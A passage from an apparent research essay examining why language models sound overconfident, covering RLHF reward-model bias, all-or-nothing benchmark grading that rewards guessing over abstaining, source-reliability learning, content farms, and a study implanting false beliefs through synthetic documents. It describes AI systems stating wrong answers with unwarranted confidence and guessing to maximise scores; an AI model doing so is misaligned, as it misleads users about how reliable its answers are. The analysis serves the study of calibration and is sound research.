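| Plus RLHF in which some prompts asked for a confidence score | 0.22 | 0.51 | 77% |
| The same, with a corrected reward model | 0.12 | 0.56 | 77% |

Leng and colleagues write that ordinary RLHF worsened calibration, but for Llama 3, expected calibration error (ECE) fell in 9 of their 12 comparisons. On school maths problems answered step by step, ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26 while accuracy rose from 55% to 74%. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average stated confidence must have risen from about 98.5% to 99.6%, so its calibration improved only because it got more answers right.

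The last two rows of the table are more informative. When some training prompts asked for a confidence score, the reward model's bias could affect that score directly, and the assistant's stated confidence became nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers then trained the reward model to score high confidence above low on answers people had chosen, and low above high on answers they had rejected. This correction cut ECE almost in half with no real change in accuracy.

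Every version had the same pretraining, so these differences must come from post-training. This evidence is more direct than any for the imitation view in the previous section. But the experiment tested numbers that a model states on request, which may not behave like wording. ECE was also already 0.21 before any RLHF, so reward models can't have caused all of the overconfidence.

### Markers in the example answers

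Some of the confident tone may come from the example answers that models train on before RLHF. This step uses the same loss as pretraining, so the model again learns to copy how often writers hedge, this time from text that developers chose.

Ulmer and colleagues counted markers in 10,000 examples from each of four public datasets of this kind. Strengtheners outnumbered weakeners in Aya, OpenHermes-2.5 and UltraChat, but not in Tülu 3. In every dataset except Aya, most markers were neutral or ambiguous.

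It would be easy to make too much of this.

Their list of strengtheners includes everyday words such as "will", "should" and "fact". "You should rinse the rice first" would therefore count as confident, and a dataset full of recipes would look overconfident by this measure.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

The rival view concerns tests with right and wrong answers as well as raters. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare a language model to a student in an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, so the student should always guess.

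A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose the exam takes off t/(1 − t) points for each one. A guess is then worth

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. If t is 75%, the penalty is 3 points. (The paper prints 2 for this case, but its formula gives 3.)

| Chance of being right | Guess, no penalty | Guess, 3-point penalty | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
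| 10% | 0.10 | −2.60 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 |

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, though possibly less than for an answer with made-up details. They propose that benchmarks penalize wrong answers and state in each question's instructions how confident a model should be before answering.

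Developers compare models by their benchmark scores. The scores don't themselves train the models, but when developers train on tasks with checkable answers, the reward often has the same all-or-nothing form. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, also argues that grading without penalties encourages labs to have their models attempt every question. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that language models used to grade other models' answers often mark fluent errors as correct.

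The arithmetic seems right to me, but it concerns whether a model answers, not how the answer sounds. "It's Nouakchott" and "I think it's Nouakchott, but I'm not sure" would normally get the same mark, so a model could guess every time and still hedge every guess. Proponents of the rival view can explain why the guesses come out as plain statements only by appealing to raters and reward models, or to part of the imitation view.

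### Errors from text that contains none

Kalai and colleagues also argue that a base model would make factual errors even if everything in its training text were true. This further weakens the case against content farms, because a model's false claims needn't come from false claims on the web.

Birthdays are their main example, because you can't work out a person's birthday from other facts about them. Suppose 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once. The share of items seen only once in a sample is a good estimate of how much remains unseen, a statistical rule that goes back to Alan Turing. So about 20% of new birthday questions of the same kind will be about people whose birthdays the model has never seen. If the model gives dates as readily as its training text does, it has to guess these birthdays, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. It should therefore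 make errors on at least about 20% of birthday questions. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had proved an earlier version of this result that did not include prompts or the option of saying "I don't know".

The general argument uses the model as a classifier. The test set is half true statements and half random false ones, and the classifier labels a statement true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. If the model can't separate the two halves well, it must give substantial probability to false statements, so it will sometimes write them. Roughly, its error rate when writing is at least twice its error rate on this test.

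The result applies to models that fit their training text well. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would predict text badly. Kalai and colleagues expect false training text to add further errors, and they note that post-training removes some common misconceptions.

They blame post-training for the overconfidence in particular, partly because models' probabilities often match their accuracy fairly well before reinforcement learning. But their birthday example fits the imitation view equally well, since obituaries state birthdays as plainly as village histories state founding dates.

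### Guessing rates in fall 2026

If this view is right about how much post-training matters, developers should be able to change how readily their models guess. Recent test results suggest that they can. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests models on factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, which also include those it answered partially or not at all.

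In fall 2026 the rate varied widely among leading models. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4% at its high effort setting, and Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had one of 51% at maximum effort. At those rates, for every 100 questions each model failed to answer correctly, Argon would give about 4 wrong answers and Astra about 51.

Rates have also changed quickly within companies. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a rate of 92%, although Astra was only modestly more accurate. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025, had a rate of 88%, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*. Writing on the web surely didn't become that much more careful in a year, so the companies probably did something differently.

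It's hard to say what caused the difference between older and newer models' rates. A new model usually has new pretraining data, new filters and a different size as well as new post-training, and the companies don't publish enough to separate their effects. The firm also changed its question set in October 2026, so the older rates aren't strictly comparable with the newer ones. Even on one set of questions, each model's rate depends on which questions it missed, and the questions missed by a model that knows more are harder.

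The rate also doesn't measure how sure a model sounds when it answers, because a wrong answer counts as wrong whether or not the model hedged it. A low rate shows that the model often declines to answer.

### Did raters learn their preferences from the web?

Someone who favours the imitation view could accept nearly all of this and ask where the raters got their preferences. Raters and writers of example answers have spent years reading encyclopedias, textbooks and probably quite a few eHow pages. If that reading taught them that a good answer doesn't hedge, the web still shaped the assistant's tone indirectly, through them.

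This may be partly true, but the web isn't needed to explain why people like confident speakers. Hosking and colleagues cite a long line of research on speech showing that a person's manner of speaking affects how intelligent and trustworthy they seem. None of the studies above compared raters with different reading habits, so there is no direct evidence either way.

If content farms influence models only through raters' habits, deleting their pages from the pretraining data would not remove that influence, because the raters would still prefer the same answers.

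Pretraining text could matter more directly in two ways. First, raters can only choose among the answers they are shown, which depend largely on the model's earlier training. Second, developers usually build a reward model from a language model that has already been through pretraining and training on example answers, replacing its final layer so that it produces a score instead of text. Some of the reward model's preference for plain statements could therefore come from the web rather than from raters, which might be why the OpenAssistant model penalised hedges much more heavily than the raters did. Researchers could test this by training two reward models on the same ratings, starting from base models with different pretraining text, and comparing their scores for the same hedged answers.

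## The view that models learn which kinds of text to trust

A third view, more hopeful about pretraining, is that models learn which kinds of text to trust. Claims and tone vary between kinds of sources, so a model that can tell these kinds apart will predict text better. Such a model could continue the page that attributes grainy honey to cane sugar and still answer a user's question the way a food-science reference would. Bad explainers would then have little effect on its answers, and the statements it made without hedging would mostly be right.

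The model has to tell reliable sources from unreliable ones, which is difficult because content farms write their pages to look reliable.

### Why prediction rewards guessing the source

In an example with invented numbers, half of the claims in a model's training text come from reference pages, where 90% of claims are correct, and half come from content-farm pages, where 60% are correct. A stylistic cue, such as a formal definition in the first sentence, appears on 90% of reference pages and 20% of content-farm pages. Within each kind of page, the cue is unrelated to accuracy.

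By Bayes' rule, the probability that a page with the cue is a reference page is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or about 82%. The accuracy of text with the cue is therefore

(0.9 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6) / (0.9 + 0.2) ≈ 84.5%

and the accuracy of text without it is

(0.1 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) / (0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 63.3%

A model can lower its loss by learning to use this cue. If each claim has one right and one wrong version, a model that ignores the cue does best by assigning the right version a probability of 75% on every page, for an average loss of 0.562 nats per claim. Using the cue lowers the loss to 0.533, and always knowing the kind of page would lower it to 0.499.

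The model can learn this without anyone labeling pages as reliable. But training doesn't reward it for preferring true claims. Pages without the cue are right about 63% of the time, so on those pages training rewards the model for giving the right version a probability of only about 63%. The model's answer to a user then depends on which kind of page the conversation resembles.

### Do models group truthful sources together?

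No source is right about everything, so a model with a general sense of reliability would have to connect sources that are right about different subjects. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed that models do this by grouping sources with similar writing styles and beliefs. They call the features a group shares its persona. They hypothesize that a model infers a truthful or untruthful persona from the prompt and writes to match, but can do so only if truthful sources in the training text have features in common.

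The researchers first tested this on Alpaca, an early open assistant, using questions about popular misconceptions from TruthfulQA. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to predict from the question alone whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, peaked at about 65%, above chance but not by much. They suggest that the probe was picking up the question's style or a false assumption in it.

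They then fine-tuned Alpaca on either truthful or untruthful answers and tested it on questions about unrelated facts. The last column is for a separate set of 83 misconceptions.

| Fine-tuning | Truthful on TruthfulQA (model as judge) | Truthful on TruthfulQA (human judges) | Truthful on the other set (human judges) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 32% | 54% |
| Truthful answers | 74% | 58% | 59% |
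| Untruthful answers | 10% | 7% | 31% |

Alpaca can't have learned the answers to the test questions from this training, so something more general must have changed. It may have learned a truthful persona, or it may just have learned to say "no" more often, which Joshi and colleagues acknowledge is a shortcut on TruthfulQA. On the other set, truthful training raised the score by only 5 points, well within the margin of error of about 10, while untruthful training lowered it by much more. So the evidence that a general habit carries over to new questions is stronger for giving false answers than for giving true ones.

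To connect personas to training data, the team trained a small model from scratch on equations written by made-up agents. Each operator had two possible meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and the team picked at random which one counted as true. In one version of the data, some agents were truthful about every operator and others about none, apart from occasional lapses. In the other version, each of the main agents was truthful about only some of the operators, with little overlap between agents.

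The model then had to predict how agents would use an operator it had never seen them use. When the data contained clear groups, it gave truthful answers for the most truthful agent and untruthful ones for the least truthful. Without such groups, it gave untruthful answers even for the most truthful agent, because the most similar agent in its training data was wrong about that operator.

The model learned which agents agreed with each other. It can't have recognised truth as such, since truth was in effect assigned by a coin flip. A network of content farms that repeat the same errors would also form a recognisable group.

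Another result suggests that a model can learn a falsehood without losing the truth. Probes could read both the true and the false answer to an equation from the model's activations, whichever agent was writing. Joshi and colleagues infer that the model computes both answers and outputs the one that fits the persona. If large models do the same, an inaccurate page about honey gives the model another possible answer, and post-training can affect which one it outputs.

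### Can a model learn less from unreliable sources?

A source's reliability might also affect how much a model learns from it. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested this by replacing the names of famous people with random aliases and fine-tuning a 2.8-billion-parameter model in two stages.

The first stage contained questions and answers about the aliases, along with definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "xyz" is the alias for Cleopatra and "qwerty" is a random tag that stands for a source. Definitions with one tag always matched the questions and answers, and definitions with a second tag never did. The second stage contained only new definitions, all correct, with the same two tags. Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions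 had the reliable tag.

Nothing in the second stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently, so it must have learned to do so in the first. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training changed how the model learned later. The effect was small but statistically clear. They also found it in three other families of language model and in an image classifier. In the original family, it became noticeable at about a billion parameters.

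They also varied how well the tags predicted reliability. When each tag was right half the time, the model stopped distinguishing between them and relied only on whether a definition fitted the other data. When the tags were 95% reliable, it absorbed false definitions with the good tag more than true definitions with the bad one. A mostly reliable cue can therefore help a false claim get accepted, so a bad source can benefit from copying the cue.

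These experiments all used toy data, and a fixed string at the start of a sentence is much easier to spot than a content farm's style. The researchers also couldn't explain why, when they asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a new tag than on those with the reliable one.

### What happens when farms copy the style

In the Bayesian example, the cue was useful because few farm pages had it. The table shows how its usefulness changes as farms copy it onto more pages.

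| Farm pages with the cue | Accuracy of text with the cue | Accuracy of text without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 84.5% | 63.3% |
| 50% | 79.3% | 65.0% |
| 90% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 100% | 74.2% | 90.0% |

If 90% of farm pages have the cue, it is equally common on both kinds of page and doesn't help distinguish them. If every farm page has it, text without the cue is more accurate, since only reference pages leave it out. A model trained on enough of this text could learn that the cue is no longer useful. It wouldn't exactly be fooled, but it couldn't use the cue to tell which pages to doubt.

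Real models do seem to favour the style of reputable sources. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 on two conflicting biographies of each of 1,000 fictional people, written in different styles, then checked which version the model assigned a higher probability. It favoured newspaper style over novels 64% of the time and over social media 61% of the time, and correct spelling over poor spelling 60% of the time. In a separate test, larger models favoured newspapers over social media more strongly.

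These preferences are mild, since 50% would mean no preference. In the honey example, though, they would make a model lean towards the explainer, which is wrong, because it has tidy, formal sentences and the forum reply doesn't.

Li and colleagues think that models favour formal text because it usually agrees with the rest of their training data. To test this, they added neutral biographies that supported either the newspaper-style or the novel-style text. The preference for newspapers disappeared when both styles had equal support, and it reversed when novels had nine times as much. This is good evidence that models can learn and unlearn which styles to trust. But the researchers changed only the fine-tuning data, so they couldn't show directly that the original preference arose this way in pretraining.

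### Does the web address give a farm away?

Defenders of the third view can reply that style is only one cue among many. A content farm can copy an encyclopedia's prose but not its web address. If the address identified the publisher, a model in the Bayesian example would return to 90% and 60%, however well the farm imitated the style.

Pretraining usually leaves out a page's web address. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each page's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text for the first 90% of training. They left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it. After 160 billion tokens, a model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way averaged 56.7% on ten tasks, compared with 55.7% for one trained without domain names. Training without domain names took 240 billion tokens to reach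 56.7%.

The address also affected the model's answers after training. The model got 60.9% of common-sense questions right when the prompt included the trivia site factmonster.com, and 53.6% when it included the message board 4chan.org. The model's knowledge was the same in both cases, so this is fairly direct evidence that a source cue can change how accurately a model answers. By contrast, adding an invented address suited to each task hardly changed the ordinary model's average score.

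It is less clear that the model learned which addresses to trust. When Gao and colleagues replaced every domain name with a random string, training went just as well, so the model didn't need to recognise the names. It may have learned from the pages which groups of pages were useful, or it may have organised the text better without judging its quality. The researchers leave this open. They ran each experiment only once, but expect little variation between runs.

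Later work supports the speed-up but shows limits. *Beyond URLs* (2025) matched the results of ordinary training on 100 billion tokens with 60 billion by placing detailed metadata before each document. Coarse labels for quality or subject made no noticeable difference, so marking pages as good or bad may not be enough. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found, using artificial languages, that models trained with metadata were worse at inferring the hidden properties of a text from a short passage. That could be a problem for an assistant, because a user's question is short and has no web address attached.

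Layout is probably a weaker cue than the web address. Developers usually remove most of the layout when they turn web pages into training text, and a content farm can copy what remains.

### Does agreement between documents expose errors?

Another cue is whether a claim fits the rest of the training text. If careful pages agree about honey while careless ones make different errors, the model could learn the shared answer and treat the rest as noise. This depends on the errors not being shared.

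In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models from scratch on maths problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov then measured what share of the total probability a model gave to the compared solutions went to the correct one. A model that only copied the frequencies in its training data would score 50%.

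| | Errors chosen at random | Errors from one consistent false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 86 million parameters | 59% | 49% |
| 418 million to 3 billion parameters | 55–57% | 49–51% |

The models modestly preferred correct solutions to ones with scattered errors, but showed almost no preference for correct solutions over ones with consistent errors. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model favoured the false solution in 72% of pairs, and at 80% it did so in 90% of pairs. The models did slightly prefer correct solutions to those that followed another consistent rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication, and Krestnikov doesn't know why.

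This weakens the reply if content farms tend to make the same mistakes. They choose topics from the same kind of search data, and a hurried writer may well consult the pages that already rank highly. The belief that pure honey never crystallizes is also common, so many pages could repeat it in much the same form. However, maths problems are very different from web pages, and this experiment can't show how often content farms share errors.

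A claim might also stand out because it conflicts with what the model has already learned. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 40,000 synthetic documents about a single false claim, such as that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The model used such claims in related tasks and often produced arguments for them when another model challenged them. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as an inverse cube law of gravity, were much less robust.

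Large models evidently have some protection against absurd claims, but a typical bad explainer isn't absurd. The honey page, for example, gives a plausible mechanism for its false claim. However, few content-farm errors would be supported by 40,000 documents all generated to reinforce one claim, so this experiment probably overstates how easily models learn an ordinary error.

Repetition can also outweigh a source's reputation when a trained assistant reads conflicting claims in a prompt. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models conflicting facts about fictional people, places and products. The models generally favoured government sources over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media users. But when the same social media user's claim appeared twice, all the models switched from the government's claim to the user's. Naming two users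 who agreed, while showing their claim only once, had much less effect. This preference for repeated text would favour a network of sites that copy each other.

### Knowing that a source is weak without acting on it

Even a model that can recognise poor sources may not use that knowledge when it answers. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, told them that a particular news site gave a different answer, and asked again. How much the models changed their answers had a correlation of only 0.03 with the site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. Larger and newer models were no better at distinguishing between sources, though the study tested nothing newer than GPT-5.

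The models had some information about the sites' reliability. When the researchers asked them to rate it, their ratings correlated at 0.41 with an established composite of expert ratings. Asking a model to rate the site before it reconsidered its answer also made it somewhat more discerning. So part of the problem is that models don't use this information unless prompted.

Some models fail to discount a source even when the prompt states how reliable it is. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave two models four-option multiple-choice questions, each with a source's prediction. Both models shifted substantially towards the predicted answer even when the source was described as right 25% of the time, which is no better than chance, or 0% of the time, which means the prediction is wrong. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) found that small models depart from Bayes' rule in different ways.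 Gemma-3-12B discounted an unreliable source but did not drop its claim after the evidence contradicted it. Llama-3.1-8B neither discounted the source nor dropped the claim.

*The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy, suggests that such failures occur because models rarely see several documents on the same subject together during training, so they get little practice at comparing them. It is also unclear where models' existing preferences between sources come from. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) counted how often the names of news outlets appeared in public training collections alongside the phrase "journalistic standards". The counts didn't match the models' rankings of those outlets.

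These tests gave fully trained assistants explicit information about a source, so they can't show how different sources influenced a model during pretraining. But they make it harder to assume that a model will discount content farms just because it has learned to recognise them.

### Does trust in a source change the tone?

Most of these experiments measured which claim a model accepted. For the third view to explain tone as well, a model's wording would have to show some doubt when it relies on a doubtful source. Next-token prediction doesn't require this. A model that recognises a content-farm page will predict more unhedged statements, because that is how such pages continue.

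Always writing like a good reference page wouldn't be enough either, because the model would still make plain statements about things it hasn't learned, as with the village's founding date. Learning which sources to trust could make those statements more accurate on average without helping a reader tell which ones are wrong.

Models don't reliably express doubt when sources conflict. In one version of their test, Schuster and colleagues included the option "Can't be answered", which was the sensible choice because the models had too little information to settle the conflict. Eight of the 13 models gave that option a probability below 10%.

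*Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) provides the closest evidence on expressed certainty. It tested fact-checking models by swapping the labels that showed how trustworthy each source was, without changing the text of the evidence. In 49 of 50 comparisons, the models' stated confidence rose when the new label showed higher trust and fell when it showed lower trust. For one baseline model, the shifts were about 6 to 7 percentage points.

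So a source cue can change a model's stated confidence. But these models had explicit labels and instructions for using them, and stating their confidence was part of the task. An assistant answering an everyday question from memory has neither the labels nor the instructions.

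## How much confident, inaccurate explanation is in the training data

The imitation view holds only if the training text contains content-farm explainers and its tone is a poor guide to its accuracy. The first condition is fairly easy to establish for public datasets. The evidence on the second is thin, and it suggests that most checkable web text is accurate.

### From eHow to machine-written sites

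Content farms like eHow depended on search traffic. In February 2011 Google began demoting low-quality sites with an update known as Panda, which affected about 12% of searches in the United States. Panda made content-farm pages harder to find but didn't remove them from the web, so anyone who later collected web pages for training could still include them.

Language models then made such pages much cheaper to produce. In 2023 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found 49 news sites that were mostly or entirely machine-written. iTnews' *AI powering clickbait news sites* described them as copying the content-farm business model with AI in place of human authors. *Watch Out* (O'Connor, 2024) reported that NewsGuard's count had reached 1,121 by November 2024. In March 2026 the count was 3,006 and growing by 300 to 500 sites a month (NewsGuard, 2026).

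Some of that growth probably reflects better detection. For the first count, analysts searched for phrases that chatbots commonly produce, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *The rise of AI-generated news websites*. That method would mostly find publishers who hadn't read their articles before posting them. NewsGuard now uses AI-detection software and has people check the results. Its count is also far from complete, since Jordaan (2026), in *He’s found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*, reported more than 15,000 such sites in French alone.

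These counts don't measure accuracy. A site qualifies for NewsGuard's list if AI produces a substantial part of its content, the site doesn't clearly disclose this, and an average reader would assume people wrote it. NewsGuard gives examples of false stories, such as one claiming that Coca-Cola had threatened to cancel its Super Bowl sponsorship, when Coca-Cola wasn't a sponsor. But it chose them because they were false, and it sells the list to advertisers. It also links 358 of the sites to a pro-Russian influence operation, which has different motives from a business that wants search traffic.

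A site of this kind costs very little to start. Rogers (2025), in *AI ‘News’ Content Farms Are Easy to Make and Hard to Detect*, estimated that adapting an older, mostly English model to write Italian news took 40,000 news texts and about $100 of computing. Some owners also buy existing news sites for their audience. Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026), in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites and Turns Them Into AI-Powered*, reported that one such buyer, Brown Brothers Media, had stopped publishing after an investigation by the news site Futurism. These purchases weaken the argument that a model could recognise a content farm by its web address, because the address may have belonged to a genuine news site for years.

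### Machine-written pages in Common Crawl

Most open pretraining collections start from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran AI detectors on 5.1 million Common Crawl pages from 2019 to 2026. They corrected for the detectors' mistakes, partly by checking how often the detectors flagged pages from before 2022, when AI text was rare. They estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text written or edited by a language model. The share has grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025.

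This estimate is not the share of content-farm pages, because it includes pages that a person wrote and a model polished. It is highest, at 27.5%, among the sites with the fewest important links to them, compared with 11.6% among the best-connected sites. The least-linked sites include those of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville, so a good deal of this text may be small businesses describing themselves.

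*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) comes closer to measuring content farms because it classifies whole sites. The method runs a detector on 15 pages of informational prose from each site, then classifies the site from the spread of scores. On sites from 2014, before modern language models, it wrongly labelled only about 0.12% as mostly machine-written. It gave that label to 20.9% of the sites that Common Crawl archived between January and July 2026, up from 2.0% in late 2022. The researchers regard these figures as lower bounds because their detector misses text from the newest models.

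Before classifying a site, they discarded any page that failed the quality rules of Dolma, an open pretraining collection. Those rules reject, for example, pages with heavy repetition or too few ordinary words. So the machine-written pages in this count had already passed a filter used on real training data. This is good evidence for the first link, at least where developers rely on simple filtering rules.

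He and Govindan also searched Bing for 10,000 wikiHow titles in 2025, which is about as close as anyone has come to sampling the searches that content farms target. Of the sites they could classify, 13.6% were mostly machine-written, and about two-thirds of the searches returned at least one such site in the top 20 results. Two-thirds of searches would return at least one even if each result independently had only a little over a 5% chance of leading to such a site.

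Machine-written sites also seem to share content farms' business model. They were less likely than other sites to offer subscriptions or otherwise try to keep their readers, and appeared to make money from one-off visits. But He and Govindan did not measure the pages' accuracy or tone.

### What kinds of pages do models train on?

Earlier audits of training data mostly listed websites. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined C4, a collection Google built from Common Crawl's April 2019 pages. They found that Google's patent site supplied more text than any other site. In 2023 the Washington Post ranked the roughly 15 million websites in C4, with the patent site first and Wikipedia second. Even these two sites each supplied less than 1% of the text.

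That long tail makes it hard to find content farms by name, because there are too many sites to check by hand. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) examined a more recent collection of 200 billion tokens and counted 18,500 domains with more than 1,000 documents each and 14.7 million with fewer.

Wettig and his colleagues sorted the pages by kind instead. They defined 24 topics, such as health and travel, and 24 formats, such as tutorials and product pages. A large language model labelled a sample of pages, and a much smaller model learned to copy its labels and applied them to the whole collection. On pages where the large model was confident of the format, the small one agreed with it 92% of the time. These are some of the formats that matter most here:

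| Format | Share of the collection |
|---|---|
| Personal blog | 22.9% |
| Product page | 11.5% |
| News article | 9.0% |
| Comment section | 8.3% |
| Knowledge article | 3.6% |
| Tutorial | 3.6% |
| Listicle (an article in the form of a list) | 3.1% |
| Spam and ads | 2.2% |
| Question-and-answer forum | 0.8% |
| Frequently asked questions | 0.4% |

Tutorials, knowledge articles and listicles make up 10.3% of the collection. Comment sections and question-and-answer forums, where someone might write "not an expert, but I think", make up 9.1%. Personal blogs are more than twice as common as either group. So explainers don't dominate the web text that models train on, but they may dominate the text that follows a heading like "Why does honey crystallize?", and that would matter more for how a model answers the question.

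The 10.3% isn't an estimate of content-farm text either. An eHow page would count as a tutorial, but so would a recipe or a Khan Academy course. The honey explainer is harder to place. A knowledge article is supposed to come from a moderated platform or a reputable source, but the classifier uses only a page's address and text, so it could easily label a tidy content-farm page as a knowledge article. It could also label the page a personal blog, which would leave it out of the 10.3%.

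A format label doesn't indicate whether a page is accurate, and Wettig and colleagues name factual errors among the things their categories miss. The pages also date from before 2023, so they include very little of the recent machine-written text. Developers usually apply quality filters that favour some formats over others, so the final training mix will be different.

### How often is web text wrong?

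The most direct measurement comes from *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025), in which a model learned to write new training documents based on existing ones. To see how many errors this introduced, the researchers sampled 10,000 real documents and 10,000 from each of two synthetic sets, and had a language model judge whether each document was checkable and, if so, factual. The last column, calculated from the others, leaves out the documents that weren't checkable.

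| | Not checkable | No error found | Error found | Error rate among checkable documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real documents | 31.4% | 66.7% | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Synthetic, from 10 billion tokens of source text | 34.4% | 50.5% | 15.1% | 23.0% |
| Synthetic, from 50 billion tokens of source text | 31.9% | 59.4% | 8.7% | 12.7% |

An error rate of 2.6% is surprisingly low for the web, and there are reasons to think the true rate is higher. Yang (2026) explains in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, a doctoral thesis on the same project, that the real documents came from DCLM, a collection already filtered for quality. The judge also gave a single verdict on each whole document, apparently from memory, so it would miss errors too obscure for it to recognise, and content farms probably produce many of these.

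The judging can also go wrong in the other direction. One published example of an error is a synthetic article that describes the glue brand UHU as "owned by Bolton Adhesives in the Netherlands". The correction given is that UHU is based in Germany, which doesn't contradict the article. A document with one wrong date also counts the same as one that is wrong throughout.

The error rates for synthetic documents are relevant to machine-written websites, but they probably overstate how often those websites are wrong. The models that wrote these documents had only a few billion parameters and no post-training, and they imitated web pages of every kind. A content farm can now use a much better model. The error rate also fell by almost half when the synthetic documents drew on five times as much source text, so it depends heavily on how the writing model was built.

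If 10.3% of the text is in explanatory formats and 2.6% of that is in documents with an error, inaccurate explainers make up very roughly 0.27% of the collection. This estimate combines figures from two differently filtered collections and assumes that explainers are wrong as often as everything else, which nobody has checked. The audit doesn't break down its results by format or topic, so it can't show whether how-to or health pages contain errors more often.

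A small share of the training data could still influence the model. Even 0.27% of a 4-trillion-token pretraining collection would be about 11 billion tokens. The example dialogues in which Šekrst found chatbots' stock denial of consciousness contained only about 0.6 billion tokens, though they were probably more effective because they came late in training and had a consistent format.

### Most confident text may be correct

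The second link could fail even if many content-farm pages are wrong. Encyclopedias and textbooks are mostly right, and if they outweigh the content farms, unhedged claims on the web will be right more often than hedged ones.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of claims in forum answers are right, compared with 95% in careful explainers and 65% in content-farm explainers. In forum answers 40% of claims are hedged, and in both kinds of explainer 5% are. Within each group, hedging is unrelated to accuracy. The table starts with 1,000 claims from forums and 1,000 from careful explainers, then adds claims from content farms.

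| Content-farm claims added | Hedged claims that are right | Unhedged claims that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.7% | 89.2% |
| 250 | 81.2% | 86.0% |
| 1,000 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 2,000 | 78.6% | 75.9% |

Without content farms, plain statements are more likely to be accurate than hedged ones. This difference disappears only when content farms supply as many claims as careful explainers do, because the two sources combined are then no more accurate than forums.

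In that third row, 20% of all the explainers' claims are wrong. The audit found errors in 2.6% of checkable documents, and even if the judge missed four out of five errors, the figure would be only about 13%. A document usually contains many claims, so the error rate per claim should be lower. This suggests that real training text is closer to the top of the table, where plain wording and truth are positively linked.

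But the result also depends on how accurate the hedged text is, and it may be more accurate than the example assumes. Zhou and colleagues found that people on Stack Exchange hedge about twice as often in answers as in questions, and the people who answer presumably know more. If hedging is partly a habit of knowledgeable people, the link between confidence and accuracy could be weak or even negative in some parts of the web.

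To settle this, a study would have to score both hedging and accuracy on the same web pages, and none of the studies above did. Visokay's and He's teams measured who or what wrote the text, Wettig's measured its format, and the factuality audit measured errors but not tone. Hosking and colleagues came closest, finding more errors in text that models wrote in an assertive tone than in text they wrote in a cautious one. That result may apply to a content farm that tells its model to sound authoritative, but the text wasn't a sample of the web, so the second link rests on inference.

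If the audit is roughly right, the plain tone of most web text is justified, because most of its checkable claims are true. But a model could still become overconfident by copying accurate pages, as with the village's founding date, and accurate pages far outnumber inaccurate ones.

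## Whether quality classifiers select for truth or for style

Developers usually filter web text before training on it. After simple rules have removed broken and repetitive pages, many developers use a quality classifier, a small model that scores each remaining page, and train only on the pages that score well. If classifiers could detect inaccurate explainers, few of these pages would reach the language model, and the case against content farms would fail. But if classifiers score pages mostly on whether they are written like reference pages, they could accept a tidy page of false claims and might reject an accurate page written in a hesitant tone.

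### How a quality classifier is built

One method starts from a reference set of text that the developers consider good. OpenAI built GPT-3's filter this way in 2020. The good examples came from web pages that Reddit users had shared, Wikipedia and books, and the bad ones were random pages from Common Crawl. A simple statistical model learned to tell the two apart by their words and short phrases.

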